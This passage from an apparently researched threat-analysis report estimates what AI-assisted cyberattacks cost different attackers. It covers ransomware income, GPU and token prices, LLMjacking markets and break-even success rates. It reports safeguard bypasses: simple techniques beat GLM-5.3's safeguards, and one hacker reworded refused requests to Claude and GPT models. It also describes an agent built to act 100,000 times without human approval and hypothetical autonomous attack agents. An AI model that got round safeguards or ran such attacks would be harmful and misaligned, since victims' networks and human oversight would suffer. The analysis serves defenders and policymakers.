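Companies that hire a negotiator are probably larger and worse hit than most victims, which would explain why Chainalysis' median is the lowest. GuidePoint's average is based on only about six clients who paid.

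Averages are a poor guide to what most attackers earn. A handful of very large payments raised Coveware's average ransom payment by 176% in the second quarter of 2026, while the median fell by half. Many of the victims who paid these large sums were law firms whose clients' records a group called Silent Ransom had threatened to publish. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes how such groups target senior partners by phone and email, without sophisticated hacking. Some of the attacks that earned the most in 2026 therefore needed hardly any computing power.

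### Who gets the money

Many ransomware groups divide the work between operators, who supply the malware and run the payment site, and affiliates, who break into victims' networks. US prosecutors said in a 2024 indictment that the alleged leader of LockBit typically took 20% of each ransom and the affiliate kept 80%, and that his share came to at least $100 million. Affiliates, who would run the attack agents, receive most of the money, but it is split among many people.

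Income also varies widely between groups. Chainalysis cites a count of up to 85 active groups, and an equal split would give each about $9.6 million a year. Davison (2026), in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*, reports that the ten most active groups accounted for just under half of the activity Check Point observed, a record-low share. If income followed the same pattern, each of the top ten would collect about $41 million a year and each of the others about $5.5 million. Income is probably more unequal than that, because a few huge payments make up so much of the total.

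The group CL0P shows what the richest criminals can afford. In 2021, it attacked users of a file-transfer product with an exploit that had reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that about a quarter of the more than 100 victims paid, probably tens of millions of dollars in total. A group with that income could also have paid the roughly $94,000 that Epoch AI spent developing its Firefox method. Coveware thinks such campaigns have since become less profitable.

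### What groups pay for people, access and servers

Conti's internal chats, which leaked in early 2022, give the clearest view of a ransomware group's expenses. The group had up to about 100 people on salaries, and press reports on the chats put typical pay at $1,500 to $2,000 a month. For 100 people earning $2,000 a month, the payroll would come to about $2.4 million a year. Blockchain analysts attributed at least $180 million in ransoms to Conti in 2021, so wages took little more than 1% of its revenue.

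At those wages, renting eight B200s for a month costs as much as 19 to 26 employees, and a month of daily hosted runs costs slightly less than one employee. An agent on its own server would have to do the work of a whole team to save Conti money, and even then the savings would be small compared with the ransoms. A group like this would gain more from using agents to reach additional victims than from cutting its payroll.

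Human and AI costs are also close for a single attack. A human expert would need 20 hours for "The Last Ones", which would cost $250 at $2,000 for a 160-hour month. That is less than the $460 per success estimated for Kimi K3. But Conti's better hackers surely earned more than its typical staff, and at $100 an hour the same work would cost $2,000. The agent's advantage is largest for someone who can't find or afford a skilled partner. It can also save time, and Axios cites research by the company Sygnia on a lone hacker who used AI to finish in 72 hours what would normally have taken weeks.

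Criminals can also buy access to a network from initial access brokers, who break into networks and sell access to them. The research firm Darkweb IQ told Chainalysis that the average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. It attributes the drop to automation, AI tools and a glut of stolen passwords. SANS, a security training organization, gives an average of about $671 for 2025. High-level access to a large company still costs far more. Brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, about 1.7% of what ransomware groups collected.

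In AISI's range, the agent starts inside the network, with the kind of access these brokers sell. At the average price, that access costs about as much as ten hosted runs of GLM-5.2.

Attackers can host malware and stolen data on ordinary servers without AI chips. Renting 20 of them at an assumed $100 a month each would cost $2,000 a month, about a twentieth of the price of the B200 server.

### How often an attack has to succeed

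An attacker breaks even if the cost of an attempt equals the expected income from it. The success rate needed for this is

break-even rate = cost per attempt ÷ (share of victims who pay × payment × share the attacker keeps)

With GuidePoint's figures and an affiliate's 80% share, the denominator of this fraction is about $53,000. With Chainalysis' median payment and 28% of victims paying, it is about $13,000.

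| Cost of one attempt | Break-even with GuidePoint's figures | Break-even with Chainalysis' figures |
|---|---|---|
| $46 (one hosted run) | 1 success in 1,150 | 1 in 290 |
| $485 (run plus average access) | 1 in 110 | 1 in 28 |
| $1,000 (one Firefox exploit) | 1 in 53 | 1 in 13 |

An attack counts as a success here only if the intrusion is damaging enough to extort the victim. The calculation leaves out the attacker's own time, but it suggests that an unreliable agent can be profitable if the attacker doesn't care who the victim is. GuidePoint concludes that insurers should revisit risk models based on how much effort an attack takes.

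Some ransomware groups already rely on cheap, high-volume attacks. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) contrasts such attacks on mid-sized companies, by groups such as Akira, with expensive intrusions at large companies. The high-volume attackers demand less, but a larger share of their victims pay than average.

### Budgets for four kinds of attacker

These figures allow rough estimates of what different attackers could spend on computing each month.

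An individual attacker who hasn't yet been paid can spend only savings, perhaps $100 to $2,000 a month. An affiliate's share of one median ransom of $59,556 is about $47,600, which would cover more than a month of the B200 server.

A small crew of four that collects three median ransoms a year would have about $143,000 after the operator's 20%. Paying each member $2,000 a month would use $96,000 a year, leaving about $3,900 a month.

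An organized group in the top ten might take in $41 million a year. Its operators would keep $8.2 million of that, or about $680,000 a month, which a payroll the size of Conti's would reduce to around $480,000 a month. The estimate combines payments from 2025 with the distribution of victims in 2026.

State services don't publish their hacking budgets, but North Korea's thefts give a rough idea of what one state could spend. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) reports that the country's hackers stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, or 59% of all crypto stolen that year. A hundred B200 servers would cost about $46 million for a year, or 2.3% of that $2 billion.

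| Attacker | Possible computing budget per month | Hosted runs of 100 million tokens | Time on an eight-B200 server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual with savings only | $100–2,000 | 2–43 | 2–37 hours |
| Small crew | $3,900 | 85 | 3 days |
| Organized group | $480,000 | over 10,000 | 12 servers all month |
| State service | millions | no practical limit | over 100 servers all month |

The figures in the first two rows could each be off by a factor of several, because they depend on assumed savings and an assumed number of ransoms. Even so, all four attackers could afford hosted inference, while only the last two could afford to run a large server all month.

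### Why revenue is not a budget

A group has to pay for an attack before earning anything from it, and the ransom may arrive months later or never. The group also has to launder any ransom it receives. Criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026), and Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it. The launderers take a cut, and converting a large sum at once attracts attention.

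Cloud companies mostly bill cards and bank accounts, so a group holding cryptocurrency has to convert it first or find a supplier who accepts it. Some hosting companies knowingly serve criminals, and Chainalysis found that state-linked hackers use them too. Iranian groups, for example, rely on commercial hosting and proxies. But these companies mainly sell anonymity and ordinary servers, which are of little use for running GLM-5.3.

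Governments have also targeted such suppliers. The United States sanctioned the Russian hosting company Media Land in 2025. In May 2025, Europol, the FBI and other agencies seized servers and arrested suspects in an expansion of Operation Endgame, a campaign against the software that ransomware groups use to get into networks. A cloud company with legitimate customers would risk a great deal by taking a sanctioned group's money.

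Large rentals leave more evidence than small ones. A yearly contract usually involves a large deposit and a conversation with a salesperson, and the provider keeps payment and login records that police can demand later. Blockchain analysts can also connect payments. Chainalysis, for example, identifies groups partly by the routes they use to launder money. An organized group with $480,000 a month might therefore still struggle to rent 12 servers under false names, whereas renting one server for two days is much easier to explain.

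### The market in stolen computing power

Attackers who steal computing power avoid both paying for it and leaving a payment record. In May 2024, the security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking for the theft of access to a large language model. A thief may use a victim's account with a provider, leaving the victim to pay for the tokens, or take up processing time on a model server that its owner has left open to the internet. Many thieves resell the access instead of using it themselves.

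The agent that Symantec described in October 2026 was built to use such models to run attacks. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reports that Symantec captured the agent's instructions over the summer with a decoy posing as an unprotected AI service. The agent was meant to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval to find more victims, steal data and install software that mines cryptocurrency. According to Markovic, its operators sent the decoy their entire working prompt, expecting a live model to carry it out. The decoy did not carry it out, so the case is evidence only of what the operators intended.

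The size of the planned run explains why the attackers wanted somebody else to pay for it. If the average prompt were 110,000 tokens, 100,000 steps would use 11 billion tokens, which would cost about $5,100 at GLM-5.2's blended price and $9,400 at AISI's rate for Claude Opus. The run would take about 12 days at the 340 turns an hour estimated earlier for an agent writing 50 tokens per second.

Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were probes or attempts to use stolen keys, so the total indicates how many people are looking for access, not how much computing power they steal. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* recorded 35,000 attack sessions against the company's own decoys in an earlier campaign, which it traced to a commercial marketplace that resold access.

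### Black-market prices

That marketplace sold access at 40% to 60% below the normal price, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, found subscriptions discounted by 70% to 90%, with customers paying in cryptocurrency. Papp (2026), in *Cheap AI Token Resellers*, describes offers at a tenth of the official price. Some resellers get their access from free trial credits collected through fake accounts rather than from theft. One such service had nearly 900 active users.

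Google's security researchers found a service that charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models. A legitimate plan costs $100 to $250, according to *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026), which also reports that Google believes the service depends on stolen keys to make a profit.

The discounts matter most for closed models. A 100-million-token run on the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19, so attackers don't need a stolen key to afford it. The same run on Claude Opus costs about $85 at list price, $34 to $51 on the marketplace, and $8.50 to $26 at the discounts Kirk found. GLM-5.2, an open model, costs $46 when bought legally, so the black market makes the stronger closed model about as cheap or cheaper. The discounts may be one reason criminals still use Claude and ChatGPT when capable open models are available.

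Stealing access to an open model is mainly useful to people who want to avoid being identified or banned. Whoever hosts the model receives the bill and the complaints, and Kirk notes that this makes an attack harder to trace. GLM-5.3 needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Few people who leave a model server exposed are likely to own that much, so most of these servers probably run much smaller models.

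### What victims lose

A small Mexican software company that normally spent $180 a month on Google's Gemini was charged $82,314 for two days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. Kirk describes a software architect who got an unexpected $25,000 bill.

Large companies have lost more. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) is based on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) reports that charges in some of these cases exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and that at some organizations they reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. In 2024, Sysdig had modeled a worst case of $46,000 a day. Kirk also mentions losses of nearly $1 million, as does Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, but some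 of these accounts may describe the same incident.

Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that one thief made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. Matching that would take about 184 agents, each making 340 requests an hour. Such volume is typical of a reseller with many customers. Victims' losses are also a poor measure of criminals' profits, because the reseller may collect $60 from a customer who uses thousands of dollars' worth of tokens.

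### Why stolen access suits short runs better

Stolen access can stop working at any moment, because the owner may notice the bill, reach a spending limit or replace the key. A careful attacker working alone might use so few tokens that nobody notices, but someone who buys a key on the black market shares it with strangers, and their combined use can cost more than $100,000 a day.

Suppose a stolen key lasts 24 hours on average and is equally likely to fail at any moment. The chance that it survives a run of *T* hours is then

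e^(−*T*/24)

That gives 92% for a two-hour run, 14% for a 48-hour attempt like those in the Firefox test, and practically zero for a 12-day run. The 24 hours is only an assumption, and some keys last much longer. The activist in Anthropic's September report worked for a month using stolen credentials.

Losing a key doesn't have to end the run, because the harness can switch to another model and resellers rotate through many keys automatically. But if access fails while the agent is inside a network, its tools may stay there for hours with nothing directing them, which gives defenders more time to find them.

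The buyer also can't be sure which model is answering. Unit 42 warns that resellers may send prompts to inferior models and search the prompts for valuable information. Someone who pays for Claude Opus could get a small open model for part of a run, and a few bad answers could ruin it. An attacker's prompts may contain passwords to a victim's network, which the reseller could use or sell.

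## Which actors can run long attacks: estimates

With $300, an attacker can buy six runs of 100 million tokens on hosted GLM-5.2, or rent a server with eight B200s for about five and a half hours. An attack is possible only with enough memory, time and access, and whether it is worth the $300 depends on what it would bring in if it succeeded.

### When an attack run pays

A run is worth making if

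*p* × *V* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the run succeeds against the real target, *V* is what a success is worth to the attacker, and *C* is the cost of the attempt:

*C* = compute + labor + (chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught)

For a ransomware affiliate, *V* is about $13,000 using Chainalysis' figures and $53,000 using GuidePoint's, after allowing for victims who refuse to pay and for the operator's share. If the affiliate pays $46 for a hosted run and $439 for network access, then spends eight hours supervising at an assumed $25 an hour, each attempt costs $685. The affiliate breaks even if about one in 19 attempts succeeds at the lower value of *V*, or one in 77 at the higher value.

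The risk of arrest can easily outweigh these other costs. If each attempt carries a one-in-1,000 chance of an arrest that the affiliate would give $1 million to avoid, the cost per attempt rises to $1,685. The break-even rates become about one in 8 and one in 31, and tokens make up less than 3% of the cost.

For attackers who sell exploits, *V* is the sale price. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a broker that reportedly offered up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit in 2024. At that price, a $100,000 search would break even at a success rate of about 3.3%. But brokers pay for exclusive, reliable exploits, and one built from a published fix, like Epoch AI's for Firefox, stops working on updated browsers within days. A state service may not put a price on a target, so the inequality rules out few state attacks.

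### Three tests and the assumptions behind them

An attack that would pay can still be impossible. The attacker has to pass three tests:

- Memory: the weights, KV cache and overhead must fit in memory that is fast enough.
- Time: writing the output, prefill and waiting for tools must take less time than the attacker has.
- Access: the machine or the provider must remain available until the run ends.

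In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers often don't state what their safety evaluations assume about the attacker, and proposes describing attackers by six attributes. Financial capacity, operational infrastructure and time horizon roughly correspond to the budget and the three tests. Technical sophistication, prior knowledge and organizational capacity mostly affect *p* and the cost of labor, which are harder to estimate.

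The estimates below assume that a run uses 100 million tokens, of which 400,000 are output. A hosted run costs $46, assuming GLM-5.3 costs the same as GLM-5.2. A server has eight B200s at Lambda's price of $6.69 per chip-hour and can process about 2.5 runs an hour when fully loaded. Few attackers would keep a server that busy, so the low end of each server range assumes a quarter of that rate.

| Attacker | Class of model | Runs per month | Monthly cost | Limit that binds first |
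|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a gaming card or desktop | 27 billion parameters at 4 bits | 60–120 | $100–250 | Memory, which rules out stronger models |
| Person buying hosted inference | GLM-5.3 | 4–11 | $200–500 | Money for repeated attempts |
| Crew renting one server for three days | GLM-5.3, self-hosted | 45–180 | $3,900 | Money, since a full month costs $38,500 |
| Ransomware group | GLM-5.3, hosted or self-hosted | 290–1,150 | $25,000 | People to exploit the successes |
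| State service with 100 servers | any open model | 45,000–178,000 | $3.9 million | People and the targets' defenses |

### The five attackers

A person with one gaming card or unified-memory desktop can run Qwen3.8-27B at 15 to 30 tokens per second. Generating the output for one run takes four to seven hours, and waiting for tools adds about an hour and a half. The table lists 6 to 12 hours per run to leave room for prefill. The monthly cost is electricity plus a $2,000 to $4,000 machine spread over two years. Nobody can cut off this attacker's access to the model, and an overnight run is fast enough for most purposes. But the models that have got furthest on AISI's ranges don't fit on the machine.

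The local attacker can make up for a weaker model with more attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker with 90 local runs a month needs a success rate of about 0.8% per run for a 50% chance of at least one success. An attacker with six hosted runs needs 11%. The local model can therefore be up to 14 times less reliable and still give the same chance of success over a month. Nobody has shown that a model of this size succeeds in even 0.8% of runs against a whole network.

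The person buying tokens gets a much stronger model but few attempts. At Kimi K3's 10% success rate on "The Last Ones", six runs give a 47% chance of at least one success. Refusals are not much of an obstacle. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while none of them worked on Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.AI. CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with exploit development. A provider that watches its traffic could still ban the customer partway through a run.

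The crew's $3,900 comes from the earlier estimate for four people who collect three median ransoms a year. That money pays for about 73 hours on the server. In that time the crew could finish as many as 180 runs, but only if it kept about 14 agents working the whole time. With a single agent, it would finish 12 to 36 runs, and hosted inference would be cheaper.

A ransomware group that spends $300,000 a year on computing ($25,000 a month) can buy 540 hosted runs or 19 days on the server each month. If 10% of the hosted runs succeeded, it would compromise 54 networks a month. Check Point counted 2,830 ransomware victims in the third quarter of 2026. If the 85 groups in Chainalysis' report had shared them equally, each would have had about 11 a month, equal to about 2% of 540 runs. A group with 54 would need several times as many people to sort stolen data, negotiate and launder payments, so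 staffing would limit the group once its success rate rose above about 2%.

The state service could own its servers, but the table uses the rental price to make the costs comparable. The service has more computing power than its staff could easily direct. The operator studied in VULONE ran about four operations a day. A hundred such operators working 22 days a month would start about 8,800 operations a month. Even at five runs per operation, they would use only a quarter of the cluster's capacity.

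### Harder jobs separate the attackers

All five attackers can pay for at least a few runs a month, so the size of their budgets makes little difference to whether they can afford a single run. Budget matters much more for work like Epoch AI's Firefox project, where each exploit cost about $1,000 in tokens and developing the method cost about $94,000. The next table shows what each budget would buy at hosted prices.

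| Monthly budget | Runs of 100 million tokens | Firefox-type exploits | Time to pay for developing the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 (person buying tokens) | 6 | 1 every 3 months | 26 years |
| $3,900 (crew) | 85 | about 4 | 2 years |
| $25,000 (ransomware group) | 540 | 25 | 4 months |
| $3.9 million (state service) | over 80,000 | 3,900 | less than a day |

The last column covers only money. A state service would still have to wait for the experiments to run, and any of these attackers might spend the money and get nothing, as Epoch AI did with Chrome.

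The time test also rules out some attackers in the Firefox case. A gaming card or desktop would take about three to six days to generate the estimated 7.4 million output tokens for one exploit, even if the small model could do the work. By then, Mozilla would often have replaced the version being attacked.

An individual could still get such an exploit from someone else. The development cost therefore limits how many attackers can create a new exploit, but has much less effect on how many can use one that is leaked or sold.

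### Varying the success rate, price and hardware use

The success rate is the least certain input. Kimi K3's 10% rate comes from one success in ten runs on a network without defenders. GLM-5.3 might do better or worse, and the rate on a real network could be far lower. This table shows the computing cost per success for three success rates and five prices per run.

| Cost of one run | 1% succeed | 10% succeed | 50% succeed |
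|---|---|---|---|
| $1.19 (hosted V4-Pro) | $119 | $12 | $2 |
| $22 (own server, fully loaded) | $2,200 | $220 | $44 |
| $46 (hosted GLM-5.2) | $4,600 | $460 | $92 |
| $140 (hosted, no discount for cached tokens) | $14,000 | $1,400 | $280 |
| $217 (own server, 10% loaded) | $21,700 | $2,170 | $434 |

At a success rate of 10% or more, every entry is well below the lower ransomware value of $13,000. Computing costs therefore don't deter profitable attacks on weak networks at any price in the range. This would change only if *p* were much lower.

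At a 1% success rate, the cost of tokens could matter, but other costs matter more. The affiliate in the earlier example spends $639 per attempt on network access and supervision, or $63,900 per success. That is more than either ransomware value, so the attack would lose money even if tokens were free. Better automation could make the attack profitable. If it needed no supervision and the attacker already had access, it would cost only $4,600 per success on hosted GLM-5.2.

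A lower hardware price also wouldn't change the conclusion that the crew can rent a server briefly but not all month. If B200s cost $3 an hour instead of $6.69, the crew could rent the server for almost seven days instead of three, but a full month would still cost $17,300. If the price of hosted tokens tripled, the person with $300 could pay for only two runs a month. Having so few runs is a serious loss for somebody with a fixed target, but the increase hardly matters to a group that can pay for hundreds of runs.

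Two conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions. Self-hosting saves the ransomware group money only if it keeps the server at least 47% busy. Staffing is the group's first limit only if more than about 2% of runs succeed. Below that rate, its existing staff could handle every success, and a better model or more runs would increase its income.

The range for the state service is wide but makes little practical difference. Even at a tenth of full capacity, 100 servers would process about 17,800 runs a month, enough for two runs on each of the 8,800 operations. However, none of those runs will succeed if they require a step that no available model can complete.

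### How this compares with published estimates

Researchers writing in 2026 describe a future kind of attacker called a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA. It would run campaigns against well-defended networks for weeks or months without human oversight, at the level of at least ten experienced hackers with up to $1 million. They guess that such agents could become feasible between 2028 and 2030. They rank attackers on a scale from the research organization RAND that lists the people and money available for one operation at each level. The last column shows how many hosted runs each budget would buy at $46 per run.

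| RAND level | Typical attacker | Most people and money per operation | Hosted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | amateur | 1 person, $1,000 | about 20 |
| 2 | professional opportunist | 1 person, $10,000 | about 220 |
| 3 | crime syndicate | 10 people, $1 million | about 22,000 |
| 4 | states such as Iran, North Korea and various US allies | 100 people, $10 million | about 220,000 |
| 5 | most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | 1,000 people, $1 billion | about 22 million |

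Even the amateur has enough computing power for about 20 attempts on a weak network. At a 10% success rate per attempt, the amateur would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, so by this measure computing power hardly separates the levels of actor.

The HACCA paper concludes that fewer actors could run long attacks, because it considers a much larger system. It estimates that the first HACCAs will need tens to hundreds of H100s, and about as many virtual machines to run the agents. It assumes a model with 1 to 10 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, the weights would fill 7 to 63 H100s, so the estimate is plausible for one or more copies of the model with room for many agents.

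They think crime syndicates could take part if a minimal setup needs about 50 to 200 H100s, but that a larger requirement would restrict HACCAs to states at first. At Lambda's $3.99 an hour, 50 to 200 H100s cost $144,000 to $575,000 a month. The ransomware group with $25,000 a month could rent only eight. One of the ten largest groups, with an estimated $480,000 a month, could rent about 167 if it spent its whole budget on chips. The two estimates therefore agree fairly well about permanent, large-scale campaigns but differ about single attack runs, which need far less hardware.

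The researchers also doubt that a HACCA could rely on hosted inference, because the provider could end the campaign by revoking access. This risk is a good reason for an agent meant to survive for months to have its own hardware, but it matters less to an attacker whose run lasts four hours and who can start again elsewhere.

Reliability could change their estimate in either direction. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could complete tasks of about six and a half hours 50% of the time, but it reached an 80% success rate only on 55-minute tasks. A campaign with steps that the attacker can try only once might therefore need a much stronger model than an average success rate suggests. But the researchers also cite an experiment in which small models with a specialized harness were better at attacking networks than larger models without one. If that result carries over to current models, memory would limit the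 person with one desktop less.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) instead estimates the harm from additional attacks that AI makes possible. It separates the success rate of those additional attempts from that of existing attackers. In its model, AI raises the success rate for the three lower tiers of attackers, but at the two highest tiers it leads less skilled people to attempt intrusions that were once the work of elites, and most of them fail. This fits the Firefox comparison, in which many people can afford some attempts but few can pay for difficult development work.

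For an open-weight model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the paper's estimate of additional harm ranges from $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion, depending on the assumed baseline. This tenfold range makes the total hard to use as more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. The paper also treats additional attacks as a fraction of current ones, but acknowledges that the volume might come to depend on AI capability instead of the number of attackers. The figures for a single server suggest this could happen, since one crew could start more than 100 runs in three days.

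No published data can show which of these estimates is most accurate. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a cost-benefit model of withholding open weights, says that nobody has measured how many attackers depend on easy public release. It also notes that AISI's price comparison doesn't measure what particular attackers pay to obtain a model or carry out an attack.

### Is computing power the real limit?

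A self-hosted run of GLM-5.3 on a rented server takes two to six hours and costs $107 to $321, so a person with a few hundred dollars could pay for one if a provider accepted the order. Hosting and the identity checks on legitimate cloud customers are therefore more important barriers than price. The insurer Resilience argues that all three hold attackers back because the model needs a data center. It is right about where the hardware has to be, but it overstates the cost. Someone who buys tokens doesn't need a server.

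Because Qwen3.8-27B avoids these barriers, Resilience expects a step change in how often attacks occur over the next several quarters, though it says it has no claims data to support a prediction of a sudden market-wide rise in insurance prices. The model was downloaded three million times in three days, so access is not the obstacle. The prediction depends on whether the model succeeds often enough to make repeated attempts worthwhile, which the download count does not measure.

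Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that privacy matters more than price. When attackers used closed models, the provider logged their methods and targets, and defenders might see those logs later. He says attackers can now use GLM-5.2 to run long attacks on eight H200s of their own, and he expects a black market in private inference to develop.

The numbers support the economic part of this argument. Eight H200s have enough memory for GLM-5.2 at 8 bits and cost about $30,500 a month at Runpod's price. A black-market provider with eight B200s would need to sell about 840 runs a month at $46, or ten runs each to 84 customers, to cover the rent of $38,500. If customers paid double for privacy, 42 would be enough. An existing service that resold stolen access had nearly 900 active users. The provider would still have to find a cloud company willing to rent to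 it, and its customers would have to trust a criminal with their prompts.

It is harder to support Saxe's claim that nothing now stops attackers from running long, skilled operations in private. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of 32 on "The Last Ones". BOSSAI's operator used inferior models because he wanted private ones, and his agents still needed constant help. Newer open models have fixed some of these technical weaknesses, but most recorded attackers still use Claude and ChatGPT.

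#### Skill

The attacker's own skill was a serious limit until recently. In a RAND study, novices and technical users had eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025 to work on hacking challenges, and they almost never solved the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. With simple prompts, the agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. A person had to intervene only when a process got stuck.

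At $25 an hour, each participant's eight hours in the first study would have cost $200, for work that mostly failed. The agent saves that labor and doesn't need a person with security training. Sperisen and colleagues used closed models, but GLM-5.2 roughly matches Opus 4.6 on bounded tasks, so a novice could probably get similar results with an open model.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of doubtful skill who broke into at least 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, often using vague prompts. The two models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker got around these by rewording his requests. Uren thinks a local model such as Qwen 3.6 could now provide the same automation. But he doesn't think attackers can simply tell an open model to run a whole campaign, and he expects people who already know what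 they are doing to benefit most.

Cheap models can also compensate for lower skill with more attempts. Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW says in CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that cheaper models now overtake frontier ones when given more time, whereas six months earlier they would have lost track of a long task. The range results make this plausible. A run with Claude Mythos Preview costs about $410 at list price, about nine times the $46 for a run with GLM-5.2. If Mythos Preview succeeded in 60% of runs, each success would cost about $680. GLM-5.2 would match that cost per success if it succeeded in 6.7% of runs.

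The same article says few people or organizations have the budget for an Anthropic experiment in which teams of agents searched for software flaws, and that the experiment used 6.5 million and 27 million tokens. The figures don't support this. At Mythos Preview's prices, 27 million tokens cost about $110 with a normal mix of tokens, and would cost $3,375 even if every token were output.

#### Defenses

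Repeated attempts are much less useful on a network that someone is monitoring. If half of all failed attempts got the attacker shut out for good, a model that succeeds in 60% of runs would eventually get in 75% of the time, compared with 18% for a model that succeeds in 10%. The weaker model costs less per success on an undefended range, but it would be a poor choice for an attacker who needs to get into one particular defended network.

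Nobody has a good measurement of how often defenders would react. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's warning that its results don't show how models would perform against defended company systems. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, which are harder and more expensive to build. Until those tests have been run, the success rates in this section are most relevant to neglected networks.

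Those networks may be enough for many criminals. Pesoli and colleagues argue that cheaper discovery of software flaws doesn't translate directly into more capable attackers, because attackers have many ways in. An attacker who can log in with a stolen password, for example, doesn't need to spend $1,000 on an exploit. They cite Verizon figures showing that attackers entered through a software flaw in 20% of breaches, through stolen or misused credentials in 22% and through phishing in 16%.

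#### Turning access into money

Pesoli and colleagues also separate the cost of generating possible findings from the cost of checking them. If a run costs $46 and produces one reported flaw, which takes two hours to check at $25 an hour, each report costs $96. If half the reports are false, as with one of BOSSAI's tools, a genuine finding costs $192, of which $100 is labor. Halving the checking time would then save slightly more per genuine finding ($50) than halving the price of tokens ($46). The attacker still has to use the flaw, find something worth stealing and get paid.

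This makes Nathan Lambert's prediction plausible for existing groups. In October 2026, Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that a leak of Claude Mythos's weights in April would have accelerated attacks but not caused a step change. He noted that GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month without much visible effect. He reconsidered his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures known as "Black October". He largely kept it, but wrote that he was nervous about it, that he isn't a security expert, and that "fine" may have been the wrong word for a period of costly repairs.

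Lambert also notes that finding an exploit is only one step. Someone using the Firefox exploit, for example, would still have to get victims to open the malicious page. An established group that has trouble processing more than 11 victims a month won't suddenly handle 54 because runs cost $46. It would probably grow as it hired people or automated more of the work, which would look like an acceleration.

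New attackers could change the total much faster. If 10,000 people each spent $300 a month on six runs, and 1% of the runs succeeded, they would compromise 600 networks a month. That is about two-thirds of the roughly 940 ransomware victims a month that Check Point counted in the third quarter. If 10% succeeded, they would compromise 6,000. Few of these newcomers would know how to collect a ransom, but some could sell their access to a group that does. Whether attacks accelerate or jump depends less on the price of a run than on how many people try and how often they succeed, and nobody has good figures for either.

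## How fast the limits move and which controls act on them

In December 2026, a run of 100 million tokens on hosted GLM-5.2 costs about $46, and GLM-5.3 needs about 390 GB of memory even at 4 bits. Better chips, better serving software and smaller models of equal ability lower both figures, while shortages and the growing size of the leading models raise them. Governments and developers can also change who gets access, but most of their controls affect only some attackers.

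### The price of a fixed level of ability

A falling price per token can overstate how fast costs fall, because newer models often use more tokens to solve the same problem. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) therefore calculates the cost of running whole benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the models that offered the best score for their price.

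Part of that drop came from competition between sellers. To remove that effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can host and which therefore carry little markup. They then divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining improvement, about 3× a year, came from better algorithms, including better training data and mixture-of-experts designs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure for science questions as 3.22×, with a 90% interval from 1.54× to 6.75×, and puts the hardware gain at about 1.3×. Together, the two gains make a fixed level of ability on an open model about four times cheaper each year.

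List prices fell at a similar rate. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price per million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, a roughly 3.9-fold drop each year. These figures are not adjusted for model ability.

If the fourfold rate also holds for hacking, which none of these benchmarks tests, the $46 run will cost about $11 in a year. That changes little for attackers, since almost any of them can already pay $46, but the same drop matters more for difficult projects. Developing Epoch AI's Firefox method cost about $94,000, and a small crew with $3,900 a month would need two years to pay for it. After one more year of falling prices, the crew would need about six months, or three to twelve months across the 90% interval.

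For an attacker who always wants the best model, however, costs are rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose by 3× to 18× a year, because the models grew and reasoned at greater length. Open models are also growing. Kimi K3 has almost four times as many parameters as GLM-5, so running the strongest open model now requires a bigger machine.

### More capacity, but not always cheaper chips

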